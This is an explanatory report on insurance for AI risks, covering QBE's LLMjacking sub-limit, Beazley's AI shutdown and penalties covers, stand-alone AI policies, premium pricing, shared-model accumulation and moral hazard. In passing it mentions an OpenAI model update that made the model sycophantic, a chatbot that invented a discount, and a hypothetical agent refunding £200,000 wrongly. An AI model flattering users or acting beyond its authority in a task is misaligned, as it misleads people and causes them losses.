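QBE's sub-limit was for LLMjacking, the theft of a company's paid access to AI. A company that uses a language model over the internet usually identifies itself with a secret key, and the provider bills the key's owner. A criminal who finds the key, perhaps in code an engineer has posted online, can run the model at the company's expense or sell the access to others. In its guide to LLMjacking, QBE warns companies against sharing keys between teams and failing to monitor for unusual use.

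In a hypothetical case, criminals use the retailer's key for 12 days at $40,000 a day before anyone checks the account, and the provider charges the retailer $480,000. Under a $250,000 sub-limit, the retailer would pay at least $230,000 itself.

Besides running up the bill, intruders can extract confidential training data or produce offensive material in the company's name. Ropes & Gray warns that a cyber policy may cover the break-in but not everything the intruders do with the model afterwards.

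Summaries of the Financial Times report give two figures for the size of the caps. Life Insurance International reports a cap of around $250,000 on a QBE policy of up to $5 million, which is 5%, but also puts the caps at "roughly 10%" of the policy's value for both QBE and Beazley. AI Directory, another summary, attributes the 10% to brokers describing the caps in general. Both figures could be right if $250,000 is a fixed amount, since it would be 5% of a $5 million policy and 10% of a $2.5 million one, but this is only a guess. The 5% figure applies to QBE's LLMjacking wording, and the only published estimate for Beazley is the 10%.

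Beazley's draft wording would have restricted payouts for AI-related losses from regulatory breaches. Beazley told the Financial Times that it was still developing the wording and hadn't added it to any active policy.

Brokers and lawyers who act for policyholders feared that insurers would cap cover for LLMjacking first and later apply similar caps to other AI risks. The fear is reasonable, because once a policy has one AI sub-limit, an insurer can easily add a second at renewal.

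QBE replied that it was "not retreating" from AI risks and was adding protection for specific new ones. It said its main cyber cover would still pay in full if an AI event led to a conventional cyber incident. The broker Assured (2026) sided with QBE in *Assured Reacts*. It argued that most cyber policies don't expressly cover LLMjacking, so a sub-limit makes clear that the insurer will pay something. It also said no insurer was known to have refused a cyber claim because AI was involved.

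Assured's last point, the lack of refused LLMjacking claims, doesn't help its argument much. If insurers were already paying these claims in full, clients didn't need the clarification, and a cap could only leave them worse off. If there had been hardly any claims, the lack of refusals is very weak evidence of how insurers would treat them.

QBE's history is better evidence. QBE (2025) announced its LLMjacking protection on 17 July 2025, nine months before the Financial Times report. Coverager described it as cover for the extra service fees and for retraining models that criminals have compromised. If the $250,000 is the limit on that cover, QBE had added a small new benefit rather than cut an old one. But the two wordings may differ, because the announcement came from QBE's North American business and the summaries don't identify which policies the Financial Times saw.

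### Would the old policy have paid in full?

The answer to this dispute varies by client because it depends on what each policy would have paid for a given loss before the insurer added the sub-limit.

| What the old policy would have paid | Effect of the sub-limit |
|---|---|
| The full loss | It reduces the cover |
| Nothing | It adds cover, up to the cap |
| Possibly the full loss, after a dispute | It replaces a chance of full payment with a certain but smaller one |

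Many policies probably belong in the last row for LLMjacking. Some cyber policies already cover "cryptojacking", in which criminals use a firm's computers to mine cryptocurrency at the firm's expense. A client with that cover could argue that it also includes stolen AI use.

Whether the exchange in the last row is a good one depends on the size of the loss. If the old policy had a probability *p* of paying a loss *L* in full, it was worth *p* × *L* to the client on average. The new policy pays the loss or the cap, whichever is smaller. Suppose the cap is $500,000, which is 10% of a $5 million policy, and the client had an even chance of winning under the old wording:

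| Loss | Average payment under the old wording | Payment with the sub-limit |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $3 million | $1.5 million | $500,000 |

With the sub-limit, the client does better on small losses and worse on large ones, and companies mostly buy insurance for the large ones. The sub-limit is worth slightly more than these figures show, because a client who has to sue for $1 million will wait longer for the money and spend some of it on lawyers.

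A buyer also needs to know whether the cap applies only to the new cover or to every payment connected with that kind of loss. Suppose the criminals who steal the retailer's key also copy its customers' records. If the cap applies only to the AI bill, the retailer can still claim the cost of the data breach up to the main policy limit. If it applies to all losses from LLMjacking, $250,000 might be the most the retailer can claim for both. QBE's public statement supports the first reading, but a client would want that written into the policy.

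### Beazley's penalties cover under the same test

Beazley's September penalties cover should be a clear improvement for some clients, even if it has a low sub-limit. For example, a policy that required a data breach would have paid nothing to the recruitment agency whose AI scored older applicants lower. A week before the cover appeared, Rosanes still described clients' own use of AI as an open question, so few firms could have been confident of payment.

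A hospital might be worse off with the AI cover if an employee pastes patients' details into a public chatbot. Under its old policy, the insurer might have treated this as a data breach and paid for the investigation up to the full limit for regulatory claims. Now an insurer could call it unintentional misuse of AI. If the AI cover has a 10% sub-limit and takes priority over the older section, a hospital with £5 million of cover would have only £500,000 for the investigation. The hospital's broker should ask Beazley to confirm that the older section still covers privacy investigations even when AI was involved.

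Nobody appears to have reported a link between the September cover and the April draft. Insurance Journal's report on the launch gave no limit for the cover and didn't mention the draft. Business Quarter said Beazley was making AI losses "more explicit" in its policies, which could mean either a new benefit or a clearer version of an old one.

The September cover may well be the finished version of the wording Beazley was still working on in April, since both concern regulatory breaches involving AI. If so, a cap of about 10% is a sensible guess until Beazley publishes the real figure. But it had five months to change the draft, and may have raised the cap or dropped it.

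Even capped shutdown cover adds protection for most clients, except perhaps those moving from an insurer like Coalition.

### Separate AI policies

Specialist insurers offer a further option, a policy written for AI from the start. They don't all insure the same event.

| Provider | What triggers a payment | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | The model's performance falls below an agreed level | No separate figure |
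| Armilla | A claim against the policyholder because its AI made errors or underperformed | $25 million or more |
| Testudo | A claim against the policyholder over harm from generative AI output | $9.25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | A loss from the failure of an AI agent | No separate figure |

The limits for Armilla and Testudo come from AgentInsured, a website about insurance for AI agents, and a buyer should confirm them with a broker. They are consistent with the wider market. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million for stand-alone policies, with premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million.

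Munich Re, the German reinsurer, sells its cover as aiSure. It evaluates a model, agrees on a performance measure with the client, and pays if results fall below a set level. CSIS mentions a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re insures this way. Such a policy would suit the bank whose fraud detection rate fell from 95% to 80% over several months. If the agreed minimum were 90% and criminals attempted 1,000 frauds in a quarter, worth £2,000 each on average, a model detecting 80% would miss 200 frauds instead of the 100 the agreement allows. The policy could pay for the other 100, or £200,000. Beazley's shutdown cover probably wouldn't pay for those frauds.

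Choosing what to measure is difficult. Banks eventually learn which payments were fraudulent, but a chatbot that advises customers has no equally simple score. A policy based on the wrong measure could pay nothing even if the chatbot does a lot of damage.

Testudo's policy covers claims by third parties for financial loss from AI errors, infringement of intellectual property, defamation, injury, property damage and accidental disclosure of data. It is for companies that build other firms' generative AI into their business, and Testudo won't yet insure the developers of those systems, Independent Agent reported. The retailer could therefore claim if its chatbot recommended the wrong charger, or if customers sued over a discount the chatbot had invented.

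Cover for discounts invented by a chatbot is rarely useful when one customer is affected, but it becomes useful when the chatbot makes the same promise to, say, 5,000 customers. Ropes & Gray cites Moffatt v Air Canada, in which a tribunal made the airline honour a discount that its chatbot had made up. The passenger won about C$800, which would be below the retention on almost any business policy.

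QBE is among the insurers that provide capital for Testudo's policies, according to AgentInsured. QBE puts a low cap on one AI loss in its cyber policies, but it also backs a separate policy for other AI losses. This is consistent with QBE being willing to take AI risk but wanting to charge for it separately.

AIUC combines insurance with testing. It has developed a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which agents are audited against. AIUC covers failures such as invented answers and leaked data, so its cover is the closest of the four to the agent cases that worry cyber insurers.

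The highest limits are much smaller than the sums in the largest AI lawsuits. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google over a false AI-generated summary, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement that it is paying itself. But Google and Anthropic develop AI, and a firm that only uses a chatbot is unlikely to face a claim of that size. For such a firm, $9.25 million may be enough.

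Beazley's new covers and these liability policies mostly insure different losses, so the retailer may want both:

| The retailer's loss | General liability with CG 40 47 | Beazley's two September covers | Testudo's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recommends a charger that destroys a laptop | Excluded | Not covered | Covered |
| The chatbot promises thousands of customers a false discount, and they sue | Probably not covered even without the exclusion | Not covered | Probably covered |
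| A manager switches off the faulty pricing system for six days | Not covered | Lost income | Not covered, because nobody has made a claim against the retailer |
| A regulator investigates the pricing system | Not covered | Defence costs, and fines where the law allows | Not among the listed covers |
| An AI agent refunds £200,000 to customers who returned nothing | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

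The last loss could remain uninsured even if the retailer bought every policy in the table. Fenwick suggests that companies cover such gaps through a captive, an insurer that the company owns. That can work for a multinational, but most small retailers could not afford to set up and run one and would have to bear the £200,000 themselves.

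## Pricing a risk with almost no claims history

Insurers cap or exclude AI losses largely because they don't know what to charge for them. To price fire cover, an insurer can look at how many of its clients' warehouses burned down over the past 20 years and what each fire cost. Beazley's shutdown and penalties covers are a few months old, so the company is unlikely to have many claims on either yet, and its competitors don't have long claims records it could learn from.

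### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the frequency of claims multiplied by their average size. If 1% of firms claim each year and the average claim is $400,000, the expected loss is $4,000 per firm. The insurer then adds a profit and its expenses, such as brokers' commission and claims staff.

The insurer also adds the cost of capital to the price. It has to hold enough money to pay claims in a very bad year, and the investors who supply that money want a return even if the bad year never comes. EU and UK rules generally require insurers to hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200.

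Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, proposed a formula for insuring AI agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the size of a loss, and probability is how likely it is. Exposure is the amount of activity that the policy covers. The ideal measure of exposure is how much the client uses AI. The next two terms adjust the price for the design of the client's system and for the client's industry. The accumulation term raises the price because many clients could claim at once.

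Suppose the online retailer has an expected loss of $4,000. Its good safeguards earn a 20% discount, its sector adds 10%, accumulation adds 50%, and the insurer wants a margin of 10% of the premium. The premium is then about $5,870. All these numbers are invented, and an insurer would have to guess most of them.

### The missing numbers

To price shutdown cover, an insurer needs to know how often firms switch off faulty AI, how long it stays off, and how much income they lose. Companies rarely announce that they have switched off a pricing model, so public incident databases probably miss most cases.

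Surveys don't supply the missing claims data. In a poll by the Geneva Association (2025), 34.7% of business insurance buyers said their firm's generative AI had given inaccurate or misleading information, or that they had heard of it doing so. The poll doesn't show how often this happened, what it cost, or whether anyone turned the system off.

Small differences in the guesses have large effects on the price, even when neither guess is obviously unreasonable. If 0.5% of clients shut down an AI system each year, for one day, at $80,000 a day, the expected loss is $400 per client. If 2% do so for six days, it is $9,600, or 24 times as much.

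The law sets a maximum for AI fines, but an insurer also has to estimate how often regulators will fine firms and how large the average fine will be. Suppose a group of small mid-caps each face a maximum fine of €3 million for most breaches of the EU AI Act. If regulators fine one in 1,000 of these firms each year, and the average fine is €300,000, the expected annual cost is €300 per firm. If they fine one in 100 and the average is €1.5 million, the expected cost rises to €15,000. The Act's high-risk duties are a year away, so insurers can't yet see how regulators will enforce them.

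Defence costs are easier to estimate, because lawyers already bill for privacy and consumer investigations. In a country that bans insurance for fines, defence costs may make up almost all of the expected loss.

Even the direction of the trend is hard to interpret. Trout and colleagues report an index that the AI agent insurer AIUC built from incident databases, lawsuits and other public data. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and AI use by roughly 350% a year, so total incidents quadrupled while incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. An insurer that charged each client a flat price could lose money even as the technology became safer to use. The analysis comes with a warning that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

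### An invented portfolio of 1,000 firms

An insurer can't set the price from the average loss alone, because two portfolios with the same average can have very different bad years. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $400,000. In one version, the losses are independent. In the other, 0.6 percentage points of each firm's 1% risk come from a shared AI model whose failure would hit all 1,000 firms at once, for a total loss of $400 million.

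| | Independent losses | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per year | $4 million | About $4 million |
| Losses in a typical year | $4 million | $1.6 million |
| Losses in a 1-in-200 year | $7.6 million | About $400 million |

With independent losses, the insurer expects ten claims a year. The chance of 19 or more is about 0.7%, and the chance of 20 or more is about 0.3%. The 1-in-200 year, which has a probability of 0.5%, therefore has 19 claims, or $7.6 million.

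With the shared model, the firms' separate faults produce four claims a year on average, or $1.6 million. The shared failure costs $400 million and has a 0.6% chance of happening in a given year, which adds an average of $2.4 million. Total expected losses are still about $4 million, but the 1-in-200 year now includes the shared failure, which hits all 1,000 firms, because its 0.6% probability is above the 0.5% threshold.

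The premium depends heavily on whether firms' losses are independent. Suppose the insurer holds capital for the difference between the average year and the 1-in-200 year, and investors want a 10% return on it. That capital costs $360 per firm if losses are independent and about $39,600 if they aren't. Adding $4,000 for expected losses and $2,000 for expenses and profit brings the premium to $6,360 or about $45,600. The higher premium is about 11% of the amount insured, which few firms would pay to cover a 1% risk.

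A real insurer would charge less than that for the shared risk, because the same capital can also support its other business and it can buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers). But reinsurers have to hold capital too, and they may cover many insurers whose clients use the same model.

Ten years of claims records would probably understate the risk, because there is about a 94% chance that they would include no shared failure. The insurer would then see average claims of $1.6 million, 60% below the true average. A competitor that set its prices from those records would look efficient and win clients. Even with no shared failures, the insurer would need about 500 years of records to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one was below 0.6%. Adding more clients wouldn't help, since they would all share the same model.

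The 1-in-200 measure can also mislead. If the shared failure accounted for 0.4 percentage points of the 1% instead of 0.6, it would be a 1-in-250 event and fall outside the measure. The 1-in-200 year would then cost only about $6 million, though the insurer could still lose $400 million. Nobody can tell a 0.4% chance from a 0.6% chance for an AI model, so an insurer also needs to ask whether it could survive the failure, however unlikely it seems.

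### What could fail everywhere at once

Firms that have nothing else in common often rely on the same AI supplier. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together hold over 80% of the market for the models that businesses build on. In 2025 OpenAI changed one of its models to be more agreeable, found that it had become sycophantic, and reversed the update a week later. An equally widespread change that made models worse at arithmetic could affect thousands of pricing systems on the same day.

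Insurers cover hurricanes, which also hit many policyholders at once, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains why a shared AI model is harder to insure. A hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses, and its damage increases with something measurable, such as wind speed. A faulty model update has no equivalent measure, so an insurer has much less to base loss estimates on.

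The portfolio example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a real failure would rarely hit every client equally. Trout and colleagues note that AI companies run several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider. A client that can switch models in ten minutes may have no claim.

Claims on Beazley's shutdown cover could still accumulate quickly. If a model provider warned its customers of a dangerous fault, a sensible firm would switch the model off, and many of Beazley's clients might do so within hours.

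Penalties should accumulate more slowly, because regulators can investigate only so many firms at a time. The exception would be a "legal shock" of the kind RAND described, in which one ruling exposes many firms. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. An insurer that reprices every year could react to a slow series of fines, though it would still have to pay claims on policies it had already sold.

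Lockton Re was one of two reinsurance brokers that published reports on these risks in 2026. Working with the AI insurer Armilla, it mapped AI exposures across the main types of commercial insurance in a February report (Lockton Re, 2026). A co-author said systemic AI events were a matter of "when", not whether. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) listed Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re as Armilla's backers. Asia Insurance Review quoted the Lockton Re report's advice that underwriters should look at how many clients across their portfolio depend on the same models, as well as how well each client manages its own risks.

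Gallagher Re and the AI insurer Testudo similarly argued in a white paper that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at once, and that existing methods handle this poorly. Bolivar reported their argument in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

Both brokers earn money when insurers buy reinsurance, and both worked with a company that sells AI cover. They therefore have reason to stress the danger but also to say that insurers can manage it. Their argument about shared models is still sound, but it doesn't include the probability an insurer needs to set a price.

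### The nine criteria of insurability

Accumulation is one of several obstacles to insuring AI. In October 2025 the Geneva Association assessed generative AI against nine criteria for insurability that the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Five are actuarial, two concern the market, and two concern society.

| Criterion | What insurers need | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
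| Randomness of losses | Losses happen by chance, in a pattern that insurers can estimate | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive it | Faulty code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | It is moderate | Fines and reputational damage could make it high |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate | Data are scarce, though this should improve in the medium term |
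| Information asymmetry | The client doesn't know much more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to verify how clients manage AI |
| Adequate premiums | They cover the insurer's costs and clients can afford them | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | There is enough cover to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Society accepts the cover | Policymakers may object to insuring harmful or biased content |
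| Legal permissibility | The law allows it | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

The Geneva Association's *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, which summarises research by Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), rated three actuarial problems as the most serious: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry.

An insurer can partly meet the first two criteria by capping what it pays. With a $250,000 sub-limit, no single shutdown claim can cost it more than that. But the cap makes the cover less useful to a large retailer, so the insurer does worse on the criterion of acceptable limits. A cap also doesn't help the insurer identify which of its clients run their AI badly.

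The results might differ between Beazley's two covers. Few laws prevent a firm from insuring its own lost income, so legal permissibility is a minor issue for shutdown cover, but it is decisive for fines in countries such as Italy. Randomness is a particular problem for shutdown cover because the policyholder decides when to shut the AI down.

The Geneva Association calls its assessment "inherently subjective", and it is better read as a list of questions than as a measurement. The association works on behalf of insurers, and several people who work for insurers contributed to the report. Its conclusion that AI is difficult to insure but that insurers should start selling cover anyway may be right, but insurers have an interest in it.

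### Who wants to buy the cover

The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people in February 2025, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% wanted insurance for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

These figures probably overstate demand. Respondents had to work for firms that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance within three years, so the survey left out businesses with less reason to want this cover. The question was also hypothetical. The Geneva Association itself described respondents' willingness to pay as surprisingly high and advised caution.

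Carrier Management (2025) estimated from the survey's charts that about half would pay 10–20% more than their organisation's current insurance costs, and about 15% would pay more than that. A firm that spends $100,000 a year on insurance might pay an extra $10,000 to $20,000. In the invented portfolio, this would easily cover the $6,360 premium for independent losses but not the $45,600 premium for the shared model. Firms could therefore want AI insurance but be unwilling to pay enough for the cover they most need.

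More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms in the survey thought their policies already covered generative AI risks. Some may be right, since many policies don't mention AI. Others may be less willing to pay extra for cover they thought they already had.

Another concern in the survey was adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest buyers to want cover most when the insurer can't tell them from safer ones. Suppose half of an insurer's clients are careful, with an expected loss of $2,000, and half are careless, with an expected loss of $6,000. If the insurer can't distinguish them, it charges everyone $4,000 before expenses. The careful firms may find this too expensive and leave. The insurer then loses an average of $2,000 on each remaining policy, and if it raises the price to $6,000, the careful firms are even less likely to return.

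In the survey, firms that used generative AI often, or had suffered severe failures, were keener on insurance. This is weak evidence of adverse selection, which comes from differences between firms that an insurer can't see. A firm that uses AI every day has more to insure, and an insurer can ask about its use and its past failures and charge accordingly.

Trout and colleagues describe a case in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several leading AI models of similar capability and age. The results varied greatly, apparently because the developers' safeguards differed. An insurer that asked only which kind of model a client used would have missed the difference.

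### What underwriters think they are exposed to

The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the firms that run insurance syndicates at Lloyd's, wrote 65 imaginary AI losses and let its members choose which ones to assess. It summarised the 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, in *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026).

In one of the four scenarios that the LMA analysed, an AI malfunction takes down a client's systems and interrupts its business, which is close to what Beazley's shutdown cover insures. Underwriters rated this scenario the highest of the four for plausibility, at 3.42 out of 5, and the lowest for size, at 2.87 out of 5.

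Respondents disagreed widely about this scenario, which the average doesn't show. While 37.5% expected a loss of less than 15% of a typical policy limit, 25% thought it could reach the full limit. On a $5 million policy, those losses would be less than $750,000 and $5 million. Almost all the percentages are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that very few people answered, possibly eight. If so, one underwriter changing their answer could move a result by 12.5 points.

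The Lloyd's Market Association acknowledged that many members found the survey's questions hard, because insurers collect little information about clients' use of AI and have few claims to learn from. Their answers are informed opinions, and an insurer couldn't responsibly base a price on them.

Members were fairly relaxed about their clients' management of AI risk, which only 18% of all responses called inadequate. Trout and colleagues contrast this confidence with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair, because the LMA asked about AI very broadly, including self-driving cars, while Deloitte asked about agents. A firm that manages its old fraud detection model well might still manage its new agent badly.

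In July 2026, Trout and colleagues wrote in AIUC-led work that, as of March, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agent risk was in silent cover, which insurers hadn't priced. They took the figure from an earlier source and didn't explain how it was calculated. Calculating that share requires knowing the total exposure, but the same passage quotes a view that many insurers don't know their own exposure because they have no data.

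The figure is therefore best treated as an educated guess. "Most" would be safer than "over 90%", and it fits RAND's finding that the largest group of insurers has taken no position on AI. AIUC also stands to gain if insurers and their clients start to worry about silent cover. The work has many co-authors, including staff of QBE, Aon, RAND, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not all of them endorse every claim.

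### What insurers do without the data

The simplest response is to set a low limit, as many AI covers do. In the portfolio with the shared model, a sub-limit of $40,000 per firm would reduce the 1-in-200 loss from $400 million to $40 million. But it would also reduce the expected loss from $4 million to $400,000, so the 1-in-200 loss would still be 100 times the expected loss. A low limit keeps the insurer solvent but doesn't make each dollar of cover cheaper to provide.

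Excluding failures of the shared model works better for the insurer. Expected losses fall to $1.6 million, and the 1-in-200 year costs about $4 million, only two and a half times as much. But the exclusion leaves 60% of the client's risk uncovered. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for now, but warn that without good logs it may be impossible to tell whether a loss came from the provider's model or from how the client set it up. The Royal Gazette reported that Gallagher Re advised reinsurers on a third option, limiting the total they pay for many related losses.

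Short policies let an insurer change its price or leave the market before it has lost too much. Most cyber policies last a year, and AI can change a lot in that time. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, an agent could handle tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as at the start. A client might insure an AI that suggests prices, then let it set prices before the policy ends.

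Insurers also use questionnaires, which can cover whether the AI acts or only recommends, who supervises it, and whether the firm can go back to an earlier version. These are useful, but clients sometimes misunderstand the questions or give false answers, and the answers describe the firm only on the day it fills in the form. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of the law firm Slaughter and May reported that some insurers are considering basing prices on how well a company governs its AI, which would make accurate answers more important.

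A technical test gives better evidence. The insurer can pay experts to attack the system, or run it on thousands of realistic tasks and count the errors. In an invented example, the retailer tests its pricing system on 10,000 products and finds 20 serious mistakes. If each mistake costs $50 on average, and the retailer sets a million prices a year, the expected loss is $100,000. This gives the insurer a usable estimate without any past claims. Testing is less informative about rare disasters, such as a fault that appears only when a competitor's AI also behaves strangely.

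Insurers can write such tests into a policy as agreed performance measures. Munich Re does this, and the Geneva Association reported that the price of its cover depends partly on the model's error rate. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reported that Armilla requires continuing assessments of a model's quality. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, suggested that a policy could pay when an AI error triggers regulatory scrutiny. If it paid a fixed sum, say $50,000, when an investigation opened, the insurer would still have to estimate the likelihood of an investigation but not its cost.

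Scenario models help insurers estimate accumulation, the combined loss when one event affects many clients. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, and 30% use the same AI model in an important system. If a fault makes a fifth of those firms shut the system down for two days, and each loses $80,000 a day, the 600 firms lose $96 million in total. The insurer can use this figure to check whether it could pay the claims, though not to predict when the fault will occur. The calculation requires knowing which model each client uses, and Trout and colleagues say nobody is tracking this systematically.

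*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a more complete way to estimate losses, using records of what an agent does, together with where the firm uses it and how many customers it could affect. An insurer might then charge more to cover an agent that often retries failed payments, even if no retry had yet caused a loss.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents choose among insurance quotes. Fixed rules set the prices from expected losses, an extra charge for stressful conditions, and expenses. One term accounts for very large losses and equals 1 + 12.0 × 0.13, or 2.56. The simulation can show how firms might respond to such prices, but 12.0 and 0.13 are assumptions, and real insurers need the corresponding numbers for their own clients.

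### Is AI risk like cyber risk?

Cyber insurance offers a precedent for pricing AI risk, because cyber insurers also started with little data, a changing technology and the possibility that one fault could hit thousands of clients. Their first policies, in the late 1990s, were narrow and had very low limits, and insurers expanded the cover as they learned. The Geneva Association expects AI insurance to follow a similar path and urges insurers not to wait for perfect data.

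AI risk is in some ways easier to price than cyber risk. An insurer can test a chatbot with a thousand questions, but it can't safely stage that many real ransomware attacks on a client. Trout and colleagues also argue that insurers should find it easier to share AI error rates than details of cyber attacks, because error rates don't help criminals or identify anyone.

Insurers have priced a dangerous technology with very little data before. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious accident at roughly one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report from the same period estimated one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. Trout and colleagues credit the insurers' engineers and site inspections for this accuracy. But nuclear reactors are few and change slowly, so an inspector's findings stay useful longer than a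 test of an AI agent that gets a new model every few months.

The opposing argument is that AI risk differs from cyber risk in the ways that matter most for pricing. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, writing in the Geneva Association's report, noted that insurers can often assess cyber risk from public data, while AI systems mostly sit inside companies. A cyber insurer can scan a firm's website for outdated software, but the scan wouldn't reveal that the firm's AI pricing agent has permission to sell below cost. Cyber insurers also mainly study outside attacks, whereas faulty advice and bias come from the AI product itself.

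Cyber insurance is not a very reassuring precedent either. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, and that prices rose abruptly after a surge of ransomware in 2020 and 2021. For insured firms, policies cover only 28% of the losses from an average breach. AI insurance could likewise leave its clients with most of their losses.

Insurers can probably price a shutdown caused by a fault in one client's own system, at least with a modest limit, because they can test the system and estimate the daily loss of income from the client's accounts. A failure of a model that many clients share is much harder to price, and more claims data from ordinary years won't solve that problem.

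Testing a recruitment model for bias can show whether a firm is likely to break the law, but not whether a regulator will notice or how large a fine it will impose. Insurers will have to wait for regulators to decide some AI cases before estimating either.

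## Whether the cover makes firms more careful

Insurance can cause moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else will pay for a loss. A shop with theft cover may not bother to fix its alarm. Beazley's shutdown cover could have the opposite effect, because it pays a firm when it takes the cautious step of shutting down an AI system.

### Making it cheaper to stop

Suppose the online retailer's engineers suspect that its AI shopping assistant is recommending the wrong chargers. Switching the assistant off for six days while they check would cost £480,000 in lost income. Leaving it on would create a 20% chance of £3 million in damage to customers' laptops and homes. The retailer would bear only 40% of that damage, because many customers would never trace it to the assistant or not bother to claim.

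Leaving the assistant on has an expected harm of £600,000, and stopping it costs £480,000, so the retailer should stop it. But the retailer bears only £240,000 of the expected harm, so if it is uninsured and looks only at its own costs, it will leave the assistant on.

Now suppose the retailer has the policy from the earlier worked example, which leaves it to bear £90,000 of the shutdown cost after the waiting period and retention are applied. Since £90,000 is less than £240,000, the retailer switches the assistant off.

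In general, if a shutdown costs *C* and keeping the AI running has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, it is best to stop when *C* < *pH*. A firm that bears a share *s* of the harm and pays *r* towards the shutdown will stop when *r* < *spH*. It makes the right decision in every case if it pays the same share of the shutdown as it would of the harm, so that *r* = *sC*. For the retailer, that is 40% of £480,000, or £192,000.

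The benefit therefore depends on who would be harmed. If a pricing system sells televisions for a pound, the retailer bears nearly all of the loss and already has good reason to stop. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) likewise argues that insurance in general can reduce harm only where something has already distorted firms' incentives to take care. The distortions Trout lists include overconfidence and managers' focus on short-term profits, so shutdown cover might still help a manager who fears being blamed for closing the shop.

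One weakness in the safety argument is that a retailer concerned only with its average costs wouldn't buy the cover. When the retailer stops, it saves £150,000 on average and its customers avoid £360,000 of expected harm, but the insurer pays out £390,000, which it has to recover through premiums. Most of the benefit goes to the customers, so the retailer would need another reason to buy the cover, such as fear of a £1.2 million bill if the worst happened.

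### Needless shutdowns and skipped tests

Insurance that makes shutdowns cheap for the retailer can also lead to wasteful ones. Suppose the possible harm is only £1 million and the retailer would bear all of it. The expected harm is then £200,000, so spending £480,000 to avoid it wastes £280,000. An uninsured retailer would leave the assistant on, but an insured one would still switch it off because its own share of the shutdown cost is only £90,000.

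The cover may also make a firm less careful before launch. Suppose an extra round of tests costs £15,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a six-day shutdown from 10% to 5%. Without insurance, the tests save the retailer £24,000 a year on average, so it runs them. With the cover, they save it only £4,500, so it skips them. The insurer would save the other £19,500, and could give the retailer a £15,000 discount for testing and still profit, provided it could confirm the retailer had done the tests properly.

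A retailer that knows a failure will cost it £90,000 instead of £480,000 might also let its AI agents do more, such as change prices without approval. The cover could then lead to faster shutdowns but also to more faults.

### What the policy's terms can do about it

Retentions and sub-limits change the decision because they leave the firm with some of the cost. This table uses the original case, with £3 million of possible harm, and a policy with a £3 million limit.

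| Cover | Shutdown cost left with the retailer | Chance of harm above which it stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | £480,000 | 40% |
| 5% sub-limit | £330,000 | 27.5% |
| 10% sub-limit | £180,000 | 15% |
| No sub-limit | £90,000 | 7.5% |

The retailer should stop the assistant when the chance of harm is above 16%. Full cover makes the retailer too cautious, while a 5% sub-limit leaves it not cautious enough, so it would keep the assistant running despite the 20% risk. The 10% sub-limit brings it very close to the 16% threshold, but only because of the numbers in this example. If the retailer bore all of the harm itself, it would stop at 16% without insurance.

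An ordinary retention affects whether a firm shuts down, but not how long it stays offline. Once the retailer has paid its £50,000, each further day offline costs it nothing until its losses reach a sub-limit. A policy that made it bear 20% of each day's loss would give it a reason to get back online sooner.

Legal scholars disagree about what retentions achieve. Trout says that Abraham and Schwarcz regard a retention as simply the absence of insurance, because the firm takes care over the part of the loss that it hasn't insured. Trout replies that even a small retention can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour, and cites RAND's large health insurance experiment. In that experiment, people who had to pay part of their medical bills used less health care than those who paid nothing. However, the experiment measured how much health care people used, which isn't quite the same kind of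 behaviour as testing software more thoroughly.

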